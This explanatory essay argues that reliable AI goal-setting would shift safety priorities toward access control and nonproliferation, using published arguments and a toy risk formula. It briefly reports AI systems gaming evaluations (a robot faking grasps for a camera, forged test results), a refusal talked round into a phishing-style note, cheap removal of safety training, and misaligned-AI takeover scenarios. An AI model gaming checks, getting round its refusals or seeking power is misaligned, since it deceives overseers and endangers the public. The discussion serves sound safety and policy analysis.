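# How reliable AI goal-setting would shift safety priorities toward access control and nonproliferation

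## What is reliable goal-setting, and why would it change safety priorities?

Reliable goal-setting is the ability to make an AI system pursue the goal its controller chose, and no other, across the situations it meets. Much AI safety research aims for this, usually under the name of alignment, because a capable system with the wrong goal could do great damage that nobody intended. If that research succeeded, this danger would shrink, but deliberate misuse would become a larger concern, because a system that does just what its controller wants is also a better tool for a controller who wants to hurt people. Safety policy might then have to focus more on who can get hold of such systems, as nuclear policy does with bombs and the material for them.

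A careful laboratory and a group that wants to kill as many people as possible might both have an AI system that can do the work of a large team of skilled biologists. If neither can set the system's goals reliably, the laboratory may ask for a vaccine and get one, or it may get forged test results or a system working on something nobody asked for. After enough of these failures, the laboratory switches the system off. The group has the same trouble getting a weapon, because the system may ignore its instructions or work against it. The group may be reckless enough to keep the system running anyway, and an accident could then harm everyone. If both can set the system's goals reliably, the laboratory gets its vaccine and the group gets its weapon. The system is no more capable than before, but the outcome now depends almost entirely on who gives it orders.

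In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call the group's success the "bad principal problem". They argue that alignment helps a malicious owner by making the system both more useful and less risky to use, since the owner also has reason to fear an accident. It is less clear how much alignment such an owner needs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) write in *Misalignment or misuse?* that deliberate misuse requires some degree of alignment, which varies with the context, so a group with a simple plan might manage with a fairly poorly aligned system. Philosophers disagree about how much extra danger this creates. The case also assumes more reliable goal-setting than developers can yet achieve. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's production models do not yet fully follow its published rules of behaviour.

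### A goal, a good goal, and the ability to reach it

The definition has two demanding parts, "and no other" and "across the situations it meets", and training can fail at either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term goal misspecification for an objective that only imperfectly captures what the developer wanted. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects while people judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. In the other failure, goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training but wrongly applies it in new circumstances. A cleaning robot trained only in rooms where everything on the floor is rubbish might learn to clear floors, and then throw out the toys in a family home.

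Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, separate the technical question of how to give an AI system certain goals from the ethical question of which goals it should have. Definitions of alignment differ in the same way. Under what Guest and colleagues call minimal definitions, an aligned system does what a particular person or organisation wants, while under maximal ones it does what is morally right. This section uses the minimal sense, in which a system is aligned if what it tries to do matches what its controller intends, whether or not that intention is good. Under a maximal definition, a system that helped build the group's weapon would count as misaligned even if it did what the group intended, and calling it misaligned would not make the weapon less dangerous.

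Greater intelligence does not supply the missing ethics either. OpenAI says it writes down rules, rather than relying on an advanced model to work out good conduct from an instruction to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what those words require and "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

Alignment is also distinct from capability. Capability concerns which tasks a system can perform and how well, whereas alignment concerns what the system tends to do with those abilities. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose definition Guest and colleagues quote, counts a system as aligned if it does what it believes its operator wants, even when the belief is false. The two are harder to separate in practice. Developers have used the same training technique to improve language models' summaries and to get the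 models to decline harmful requests. A system that does what people ask is also worth more, so companies would pay for that even if nobody worried about safety.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A modern AI model is a network of simple connected units, and its weights are the learned numbers that set the strength of each connection. Developers don't write a goal into the model directly. They start with useless weights and improve them through training, which has two main stages.

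In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, images or sound. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power these chips supply, both for training a model and for running it later, is called compute. Pretraining produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but no settled way of using it.

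Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, and this can change its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. They may show the model examples of the conduct they want. They may also reward some answers and penalise others, often according to the preferences of human judges. Developers try to set goals mostly at this stage, and they do it indirectly, by adjusting numbers in the model until its behaviour looks right. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes.

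Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Most companies therefore keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers send requests over the internet, sometimes with limited fine-tuning. An open-weight release, which publishes the weights for anyone to download, cannot be undone because the developer cannot recall the copies.

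A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without the file through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, although the method needs a stronger "teacher" to copy and so cannot advance the frontier by itself. Access matters largely because taking over a powerful model is much cheaper than making one.

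### Who is the principal?

The principal is the person or body whose goals an AI system is made to serve. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates work to an agent. The principal is obvious when one machine has one owner, but a commercial AI model has at least three candidates.

The developer trains the model and decides what it should refuse, while the paying user gives it daily instructions. Following those instructions usually suits the developer, since satisfied customers keep paying. To settle conflicts, OpenAI uses a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the businesses that build products on its models, and from users. No customer can override certain rules, such as the one against helping a user make a bomb. Other rules are defaults that a user can change. For example, the model should normally avoid abusing people, but it can write a comic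 insult for a user who asks for one.

Under this ranking, a model that reliably serves a decent developer will refuse a customer who wants help with an attack, so better alignment *reduces* misuse. Guest and colleagues give an example of what happens when the user comes first. OpenAI initially trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users and only afterwards to be harmless. When a tester of the earlier version posed as a radical opposed to AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. In one sense, that version was well aligned with its user, whoever that was.

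The third candidate is a person who has copied the weights, whether by theft or by lawful download. This person can remove the developer's rules by fine-tuning the model, and so become its principal. According to Guest and colleagues, largely removing the safety training from large language models took hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers as of 2023. Better methods of goal-setting would presumably help this person too, unless developers also found a way to make a model resist retraining by strangers.

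The developer itself may have bad intentions. An authorised holder, meaning a company, government or official that lawfully controls a powerful AI system, may still want to misuse it. Protecting the weights from theft does not address this risk.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The usual classification of AI risks comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Accident risk is the risk that an AI system does serious harm that no person intended. A typical case is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do serious harm, for example by faking video of a politician to disrupt an election. Analysts already used these two categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which the technology changes incentives so that even sensible people make dangerous choices.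 For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, governments could lose that confidence, and a frightened government might escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if the AI worked as designed and the people using it wanted only to defend themselves.

Accidents call for more careful engineering, while misuse calls for changing what malicious people want or what they can get. Structural risk changes little when any one person behaves better, so it calls for rules or agreements that bind many parties at once.

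Accidents can have structural causes, such as competitive pressure. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. No advance in setting the car's goals would have prevented the crash.

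Reliable goal-setting would mainly reduce accident risk, but only part of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want, and mistakes, where it causes harm without realising. Their example of a mistake is an AI system that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Such a system may have exactly the goal its operators chose, so reliable goal-setting might not prevent the mistake. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misalignment or misuse, since ordinary safety engineering already handles human mistakes fairly well. If they are right, the accidents that remain would mostly be smaller ones.

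Their scheme defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which leaves out a developer who does the harm on purpose. The broader definition, deliberate serious harm by anyone, includes that case.

### A fixed budget

Misuse can become a larger share of AI risk even if it gets no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm from AI is 100 points: 60 from accidents, 30 from misuse and 10 from structural causes. If better goal-setting removes 50 of the accident points, the total falls to 50 and the share from misuse doubles from 30 to 60 per cent. If obedient systems also make malicious people more effective, the harm from misuse rises too.

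Funding should depend, however, on how much harm the next dollar or engineer would prevent, rather than on each risk's share of the harm. A large risk that no remedy reduces may deserve less money than a small one with a cheap fix. Funding should also depend on who is already paying. Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risk over work that mainly makes systems more useful, because companies have a strong incentive to fund usefulness themselves.

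Society can defend against AI misuse at several points. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" in which a malicious person gains access to a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Access control works at the start of the chain and covers any measure that limits who can obtain, alter or use a powerful AI system. These measures range from guarding model weights to know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to verify who a customer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. Nonproliferation is a policy by which one or more governments try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders. Resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks that use the capability, on the assumption that some attackers will have it anyway.

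Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures late in the chain when they are enough, because limits on access almost always block some legitimate use. They expect such limits to become more necessary as the possible harms grow.

Spending on resilience is currently low. Bengio and colleagues note that seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute for safeguarding societal systems total up to £4 million, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes that includes AI resilience.

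Money is also easier to move than talent or political attention. A researcher who has spent ten years training neural networks can't become a specialist in data centre security just by changing grants, and a legislature that has just fought over chip exports may have little patience left for a bill on vaccines. The question is therefore how much of a fixed budget of money, talent and political attention each priority should get, and when that split should change as goal-setting becomes more reliable.

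## Does making AI obey its controller increase the danger of misuse?

An AI system that reliably obeyed its controller would be harder for customers to misuse but easier for the controller, whether that is the developer or a thief who has retrained a stolen copy. Some philosophers go further and argue that progress on alignment could make the world as a whole less safe. Put together from its several versions, the argument runs like this:

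1. An aligned system does what its principal wants.
2. Some principals want to do serious harm, or will come to want it.
3. Such a principal can do more harm with an aligned system than with an unreliable one.
4. Progress on alignment will reach some of these principals.
5. So progress on alignment increases the harm from misuse.
6. The increase may be larger than the harm from accidents that the same progress prevents.
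7. So progress on alignment can raise the risk of catastrophe.

Someone can accept the first five steps and still think alignment work is well worth doing, because the conclusion depends on how two kinds of harm compare. Much of the disagreement is about that comparison, and most of the rest is about whether dangerous people would get hold of aligned systems at all.

### Power for whoever gives the orders

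In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich gave a version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans in all or virtually all cognitive abilities. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report it, a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. People who controlled the only such system, or nearly the only one, might have far more power than any present technology can give. For example, they could secretly take control of a country or manipulate its population into accepting them as leaders.

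A controller's initial good intentions would offer only limited protection, because power changes people and someone else eventually takes over. Obedient AI would remain dangerous as long as anyone could give it orders, even if engineers largely ended the danger from misaligned AI by learning to set its goals.

The "bad principal problem" described by Guest and colleagues can arise without AI that surpasses humans at everything. One of their examples is a totalitarian government that entrenches its power by using aligned systems for mass surveillance. Better alignment would make such a system safer and more useful for the government, because the system would be less likely to leak files or flag the secret police's own officers as suspects.

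Even a modest improvement in alignment might be enough to make malicious principals willing to use an AI system. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe and very safe systems. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer leaves it switched off, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, society is mostly safe from accidents and from misuse by customers. In between, the risk can be low enough for the developer to accept but still too high for everyone else, who would suffer most of the damage. Guest and colleagues have ordinary developers in mind, but malicious principals could be in the same position, since those who care little about bystanders would accept a high chance of accidents.

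Fear of accidents would do least to deter the rare people who want as many deaths as possible. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and then tried to bring it about. A historian quoted by Nielsen says the police found that the cult had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It had the motive and much of the material, but it was not very good at using the material. A capable AI system that followed the cult's orders might have made up for that lack of skill.

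### Yum's argument from easy alignment

*Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024) challenges a proposal to make alignment easier by building language agents. A language agent is an AI system in which a language model does most of the thinking, while text files hold the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents are less prone to goal misspecification. Older methods often reward a machine according to a formula, which it can satisfy without doing what its designers intended. One agent, rewarded for raising the underside of a red Lego brick, turned the brick upside down instead of stacking it. A language agent can take the instruction in plain English and apply common sense to it, and people can read its plans to see what it will do next.

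Yum grants that this might work, but points out that making it easier to give an AI system any goal also makes it easier to give it a harmful one. Armies, repressive governments and criminal organisations would then have more reason to build harmful systems, and some states might build them only because they feared that a rival would. An organisation that wanted AI to help build a biological weapon might hesitate for fear of an unintended error, but it would hesitate less if it could read and check the system's plans. Yum adds that people could try to build harmful systems because they believed alignment had become easy, even if it had not.

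Yum's main claim is only that language agents raise the risk that malevolent people will build harmful AI. He then argues, more speculatively, that their overall effect is likely to be negative. An engineered disease that wiped out humanity would be irreversible, whereas no benefit of AI guarantees that humanity survives. Useful systems also tend to take longer to deploy, since a tool for detecting cancer must be tested and approved, while a criminal can deploy a harmful tool at once. And causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. Even so, Yum calls it "too rash" to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely.

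Yum doubts that keeping such systems away from malicious people, or training them to refuse harmful requests, would work for long. Hackers steal software, some malicious people are already insiders, and others would behave responsibly until they got access. To show how refusals can fail, he cites a journalist who asked ChatGPT for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving something away. ChatGPT refused, but then wrote a convincing technical-support note urging the journalist's editor to install a system update.

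That example supports Yum's argument less than it seems to. If a stranger can talk a model out of its rules, its developer has not achieved reliable goal-setting. Theft and malicious insiders support his case better, because they would remain threats even if the model were reliably aligned with its developer.

### What the comparison has to include

Kirk-Giannini, one of the two philosophers who proposed the language agents, replies to Yum in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. He agrees that malicious use is a serious danger and that there may be hard trade-offs between preventing it and preventing a loss of control. But he rejects Yum's conclusion that alignment probably makes the world less safe, because he thinks Yum compares the wrong things.

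Yum lists good outcomes of powerful aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and higher productivity, and bad ones, such as surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. Kirk-Giannini objects that most of these would probably happen anyway, because they depend on progress in computer vision and language models that is likely to continue whether or not anyone solves alignment. To judge alignment work, one should compare a world that has it with one in which AI research continues at its normal rate without it. Only the additional surveillance that alignment makes possible should count against it, not a system that a government would run in both worlds.

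The table also leaves out the very outcome that alignment is meant to prevent, a catastrophe in which people lose control of a powerful AI system. With that included, alignment work makes the world less safe only if:

*added expected harm from misuse > expected harm from accidents that it prevents*

Expected harm here means the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all bad outcomes. Yum offers little on the expected harm from misaligned AI. He says the results of misalignment are often fairly harmless, and mentions a system that was supposed to write Christmas carols but wrote nonsense. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of advanced systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, not simple systems that produce nonsense.

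This reply defeats Yum's speculative verdict but not his main claim, because language agents could still help malevolent designers even if they did more good than harm overall. Kirk-Giannini identifies the two quantities someone would have to estimate to tell whether alignment reduces the total risk, but he doesn't show that it does. At present, any estimates of those quantities would be largely guesses.

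### Would dangerous AI arrive as fast without alignment?

Kirk-Giannini's baseline assumes that AI would keep improving at its normal rate without alignment work, but an argument by Michael Nielsen gives a reason to doubt this. Nielsen has compared practical alignment work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, AI that behaved unpredictably would attract fewer customers and less investment, and governments would be less willing to tolerate it.

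The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of fine-tuning in which developers train a second model to predict human judges' preferences and use it to score the first model's answers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Chatbots without it were often offensive. Nielsen says it played a crucial role in the launch of ChatGPT, which became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history and helped set off a race between companies. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products sell. There is no comparable market for keeping dangerous technologies from spreading. Nielsen also expects armed forces and intelligence agencies to develop their own variants of these techniques, with fewer restrictions.

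Some readers took Nielsen to be saying that nobody should align AI. Nielsen replied by comparing alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help a swimmer whose arms are weak, but training only the arms would eventually make the swimmer slower. On this view, alignment is one part of safety, and its success is a poor measure of overall safety, because the basic danger is the destructive power that AI gives to whoever or whatever controls it.

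Alignment work seems to have sped up the development of polite chatbots, but it is unclear by how much. Companies stood to make a great deal of money from them, so they would presumably have found some way to build them anyway. However, the forum post *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* notes that Christiano worked on the method before profit-seeking researchers did, which suggests some acceleration. The bomb comparison also exaggerates the effect of poor alignment. Poor alignment would slow the spread of AI much less than a random trigger would slow the building of bombs, because a chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still be worth paying for, while a bomb that explodes at random is useless to everyone.

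The same post argues that a method good enough to make bad AI feasible is presumably good enough to make good AI too. This reassurance covers only AI whose own goals go wrong, which is what the post means by "bad AI". A method that corrects those goals does not protect against an owner who chooses harmful ones.

### A dilemma that the definition does not prove

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the two dangers as a dilemma, because misaligned AGI may take over and some people may use aligned AGI to subjugate the rest.

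The case for the first half rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to seize them even if nobody had asked it to. Critics object that an AI system might act on a collection of learned habits rather than plan towards one fixed goal, and so might not seek power without limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that training selects useful habits, and that seeking power could be one of them. They consider the argument for a takeover credible but not established.

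Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show that the second half isn't true by definition. Friederich treats it almost as if it were, because a system that does whatever its operators want will do terrible things when they want terrible things. If a system serves the goals of a group A, it gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside A, so those people are in danger. If A is one dictator, that means nearly everybody. But the definition of alignment doesn't say how large A is, and A could contain every being whose interests matter morally, which would leave nobody outside it.

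So the danger comes from aligning AI with a narrow group, not from alignment itself. This distinction helps little in practice. The members of a group broad enough to avoid the danger would want incompatible things, and somebody would have to decide how the system settles their conflicts. Companies also have a financial reason to serve paying customers first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that whoever controls a model can use alignment techniques to overwrite its original goals, which would expose even the people the designers meant to include.

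Alignment also comes in degrees. In the best case, a system would be aligned well enough that it never tries to take over, but too poorly for anyone to carry out a long and complicated plot with it. In the worst case, it would be reliable enough to help with a single devastating attack but not reliable enough to remain under control afterwards. So each gain in safety from accidents does not necessarily increase the risk of misuse by a fixed amount.

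The danger of misuse also depends on whether a system's goals change when its principal's do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if the system's goals match the principal's current goals, and dynamic if they keep matching as the principal's goals change. Suppose a government builds a system to run fair elections, and a later government wants to rig them. A statically aligned system would still try to run fair elections, while a dynamically aligned one would help rig them. Dynamic alignment is therefore more useful for misuse, especially for plots with many steps, where plans change along the way.

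Static alignment has its own risk, though. If the first government had described a fair election badly, the system would be misaligned, because it would keep pursuing the bad description and resist correction. For this reason, many safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a new controller could use the same property to turn the system to another purpose.

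### What current techniques make possible

Since the definition doesn't settle the matter, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at the techniques that developers actually use. One family of techniques trains models on feedback. It includes Christiano's method and constitutional AI, in which a language model gives the feedback according to written principles, so developers need fewer human judges. Developers usually want this training to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are just as valuable to a user who wants to make a poison as to one who wants to make a medicine. Only the harmlessness training works against the poisoner, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can cheaply undo it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to refuse.

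"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the method, acknowledges that constitutional AI makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" because it helps creators train any system to behave as they intend.

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with some trait, such as honesty. Inserting that pattern while the model is running makes it more honest, and inserting the opposite pattern makes it less honest. The technique can also make a model more or less inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary customers can't use it, but the designer can, and so can anyone who has stolen or downloaded the weights.

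Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse. They call this speculative, and they examine only a few techniques in a fast-moving field. They also think some safety research may avoid much of the trade-off. Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, makes the model harder to trick without giving anybody a new way to choose what it does. An advanced AI agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might also resist most of it, although many customers would prefer an obedient assistant.

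None of this leads them to reject alignment. Even if alignment always increased misuse, they write, it could still be worth having, depending on how its benefits compared with the added misuse. They recommend that safety tests cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

### Censorship as a test case

So far the argument has mostly concerned systems that don't exist yet. Ball and Hackemann (2026) show in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and political manipulation, which many people would call misuse.

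A controller can intervene at three stages. Filtering the text on which a model first trains costs the most. It also has the deepest effect, because a model can't easily repeat what it has never read. Fine-tuning costs less and still makes a lasting change. The cheapest option is to alter the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation or add a filter that blocks some of its answers, neither of which changes the model itself.

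Ball and Hackemann find examples of all three in China. Companies there filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords. The internet regulator reportedly requires each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Technically, this censorship is much the same as teaching a model not to explain how to make a bomb.

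Their main American example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because somebody had edited its hidden instructions. But one new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler. An owner with more reliable control could have had the political slant without the scandal. This shows, on a small scale, how better goal-setting would help a principal whose aims others object to.

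These cases are good evidence that alignment methods serve whoever controls the model, and that governments can obtain the methods without stealing them. They are weaker evidence about how much harm the methods add, because censorship is much older than AI and, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can also ban a model it dislikes. Showing that the methods could contribute to a catastrophe, and not only to censorship, would take further evidence. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They call for independent audits, competition between models, and more thought from researchers about how others could use their methods.

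### Which steps hold up?

Some people certainly want to do serious harm, and they could plausibly do more of it with an obedient system, at least if their plans have many steps. But the effect of alignment progress on misuse depends on who the would-be misuser is, so the claim that it increases misuse is too broad. The table assumes that a developer gets better at making a model follow the developer's own rules.

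| Who wants to misuse the model | Effect of better alignment with the developer |
|---|---|
| A customer of a well-meaning developer | Less misuse, because the model refuses more reliably |
| The developer, or a government that can command the developer | More misuse, because the model carries out harmful plans more reliably |
| Someone who has copied the weights | Less misuse at first, and possibly more once that person has retrained the model |
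| A group with no access to a capable model | No direct effect |

Customers far outnumber developers and thieves, so better alignment could well reduce the number of harmful incidents. But it could make the worst ones worse, because developers and thieves can use a model without the limits placed on customers. Nobody has established whether the total harm from misuse would rise or fall, or how that change would compare with the harm from accidents that alignment prevents. Yum's conclusion that the overall effect is probably negative depends on both. The weaker conclusion that progress on alignment *can* raise the risk of catastrophe still holds. It would be true, for instance, if accidents were unlikely anyway and a malicious government owned the best model.

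The danger depends largely on whether aligned systems reach the people who would misuse them. Researchers publish many of their alignment methods, so a malicious group can learn them. But the group also needs a model powerful enough to be worth controlling, and few organisations can build one. A group that can't build one could steal a model's weights and retrain it, and any published improvement in alignment methods could then make the stolen copy more obedient to the group.

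## Which safety measures would gain importance, and which would lose it?

If AI goal-setting were reliable, work to prevent accidents would matter less, and measures that keep malicious people from controlling a powerful system would matter more. Reducing the number of people in control, whoever they are, would still help, but probably less than it does now. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these changes fit together, but it does not estimate the actual risks.

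### A formula for accidents and misuse

Suppose that *n* parties can set the goals of a powerful AI system. A party could be a company, a government or a thief with a copy of the weights, but not a customer who can only send requests. The formula needs four more quantities:

- *r* is the reliability of goal-setting, from 0 (the system ignores its controller's goal) to 1 (it always pursues that goal).
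- *a* is the chance that a party causes a catastrophic accident over some period, say ten years, when *r* is 0.
- *m* is the share of parties that are malicious.
- *s* is the chance that a malicious party with full control of its system causes a catastrophe on purpose.

The accident risk from each party is *a*(1 − *r*), which shrinks to nothing as *r* approaches 1. The misuse risk is *msr*, because the party has to be malicious, the system has to obey, and the attack has to work. Adding the two and multiplying by the number of parties gives:

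*expected catastrophes = n[a(1 − r) + msr]*

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a simpler formula of this kind. He multiplied the number of people or groups able to end civilisation by the yearly chance that each would do so, "intended or not". The median survival time is about 0.7 divided by that product. To estimate how many people might one day be able to engineer a plague, he counted the roughly 180,000 scientists with at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, which puts the median survival time at 3.8 years. If a plague also required a lot of money, and only 2,755 entities could manage it, the median would be 251 years. The number of capable parties can therefore matter a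 great deal even when each is very unlikely to end civilisation. The formula above splits Sotos's single chance into accidents and misuse because better goal-setting pushes them in opposite directions.

Now take *n* = 20, *a* = 0.02, *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.1. One of the 20 parties is then malicious.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.05 | 0.099 |
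| Total | 0.25 | 0.103 |
| Share from misuse | 20% | 96% |

Better goal-setting cuts the total by more than half, although attacks nearly double. Almost all the remaining risk comes from misuse.

### Fewer parties, or fewer malicious ones?

Removing one party at random prevents 0.0125 expected catastrophes at *r* = 0.5 but only about 0.005 at *r* = 0.99, because most parties are well-meaning and have few accidents at the higher reliability. Removing the malicious party prevents 0.06 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.099 at *r* = 0.99. At *r* = 0.99, the other 19 parties together account for less than 0.004.

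The formula can also compare whole measures. The figures below are the expected catastrophes that each would prevent.

| Measure | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the remaining unreliability | 0.075 | 0.0015 |
| Exclude half the parties at random | 0.125 | 0.052 |
| Run a check with an even chance of excluding the malicious party, and nobody else | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Halve the chance that an attack succeeds | 0.025 | 0.050 |

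Further work on reliability becomes fifty times less valuable. The blanket limit loses much less value, so access control becomes more important relative to alignment work. Within access control, selective exclusion becomes more valuable relative to blanket limits. The blanket limit prevents about four times as much harm as the selective check at *r* = 0.5, but the two prevent nearly the same amount at *r* = 0.99, where the blanket limit still shuts out nine or ten parties who would have used the system well.

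The formula leaves out what those parties lose, so it makes blanket limits look better than they are. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, a rule that stops a language model from writing anything about violence also stops it from analysing a violent novel. They think limits on access are most justified when the possible harm is severe, other measures do too little, and the limit can be narrow. Reliable goal-setting would probably make blanket limits less useful and also increase what each excluded party loses, because the tool would be better.

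Selective exclusion depends on identifying who is malicious, and Yum doubts that anyone can do this reliably for long. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the others. Among these 20 parties it would reject, on average, 0.8 malicious ones and 1.9 innocent ones. That could be justified if the harm is great enough. But a check that does no better than chance would restrict malicious and innocent parties alike, as a blanket limit does, and would add paperwork.

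### When better control makes things worse

Raising *r* increases the total risk only if *ms* is greater than *a*, which is Kirk-Giannini's comparison in symbols. In the example, *ms* is 0.005 and *a* is 0.02, so better control lowers the total risk. Yum's pessimistic conclusion about alignment requires *ms* to be greater than *a*. With the other numbers unchanged, more than a fifth of the parties would have to be malicious, or each malicious party would need more than a 40 per cent chance of success.

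People who disagree about alignment often seem to assume different values of *a*. Yum's remark that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly implies a small *a*, which makes his conclusion easier to reach. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe loss of control as the default outcome if developers soon build AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants countries to prepare for an eventual halt to frontier AI development. If they are right, *a* is close to 1 for such systems, and *ms* could hardly exceed *a*.

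This disagreement affects some of the results above more than others. As *r* rises, removing a random party loses value only if *a* is greater than *ms*, and removing a malicious one gains value only if *s* is greater than *a*, meaning that a determined attacker with an obedient system is more dangerous than an ordinary party with an uncontrollable one. But misuse makes up a growing share of the risk as *r* rises for any nonzero values of the other numbers. The case for devoting a larger share of effort to misuse is therefore stronger than the case that any one measure will prevent more harm than it does today.

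### What the formula leaves out

The number of parties and the malicious share probably depend on *r*, although the formula treats them as fixed. Better control could attract more malicious people by removing the fear of accidents that Guest and colleagues describe. In the example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the expected number of catastrophes by 0.147, but each additional malicious party then raises it by 0.099, so two more would outweigh the gain. Additional well-meaning parties matter less, but if the malicious share stayed at 5 per cent, growth from 20 parties to 49 would also cancel the gain.

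*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a similar effect among states that might secretly build a nuclear bomb. AI tools could replace some of the practical know-how needed to build one, and states might also fear that rivals were building bombs undetected. In the scenario with the most powerful AI, adding two or three more states more than triples the cumulative risk of undetected proliferation within ten years, to 76 per cent. In the scenario with the weakest AI, adding them makes no difference. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how many malicious parties reliable goal-setting would attract, but they show that a few more entrants can matter more than a large improvement elsewhere.

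Reliability also differs between parties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build AGI, gives both competitors the same risk of misalignment, but notes that the risks would differ if one invested more in safety research. If one well-meaning party stayed at *r* = 0.5 while the others reached 0.99, it would contribute 0.01 expected catastrophes, fifty times as much as each of the others. Excluding careless parties would therefore still be useful, and screening only for bad intentions would miss them.

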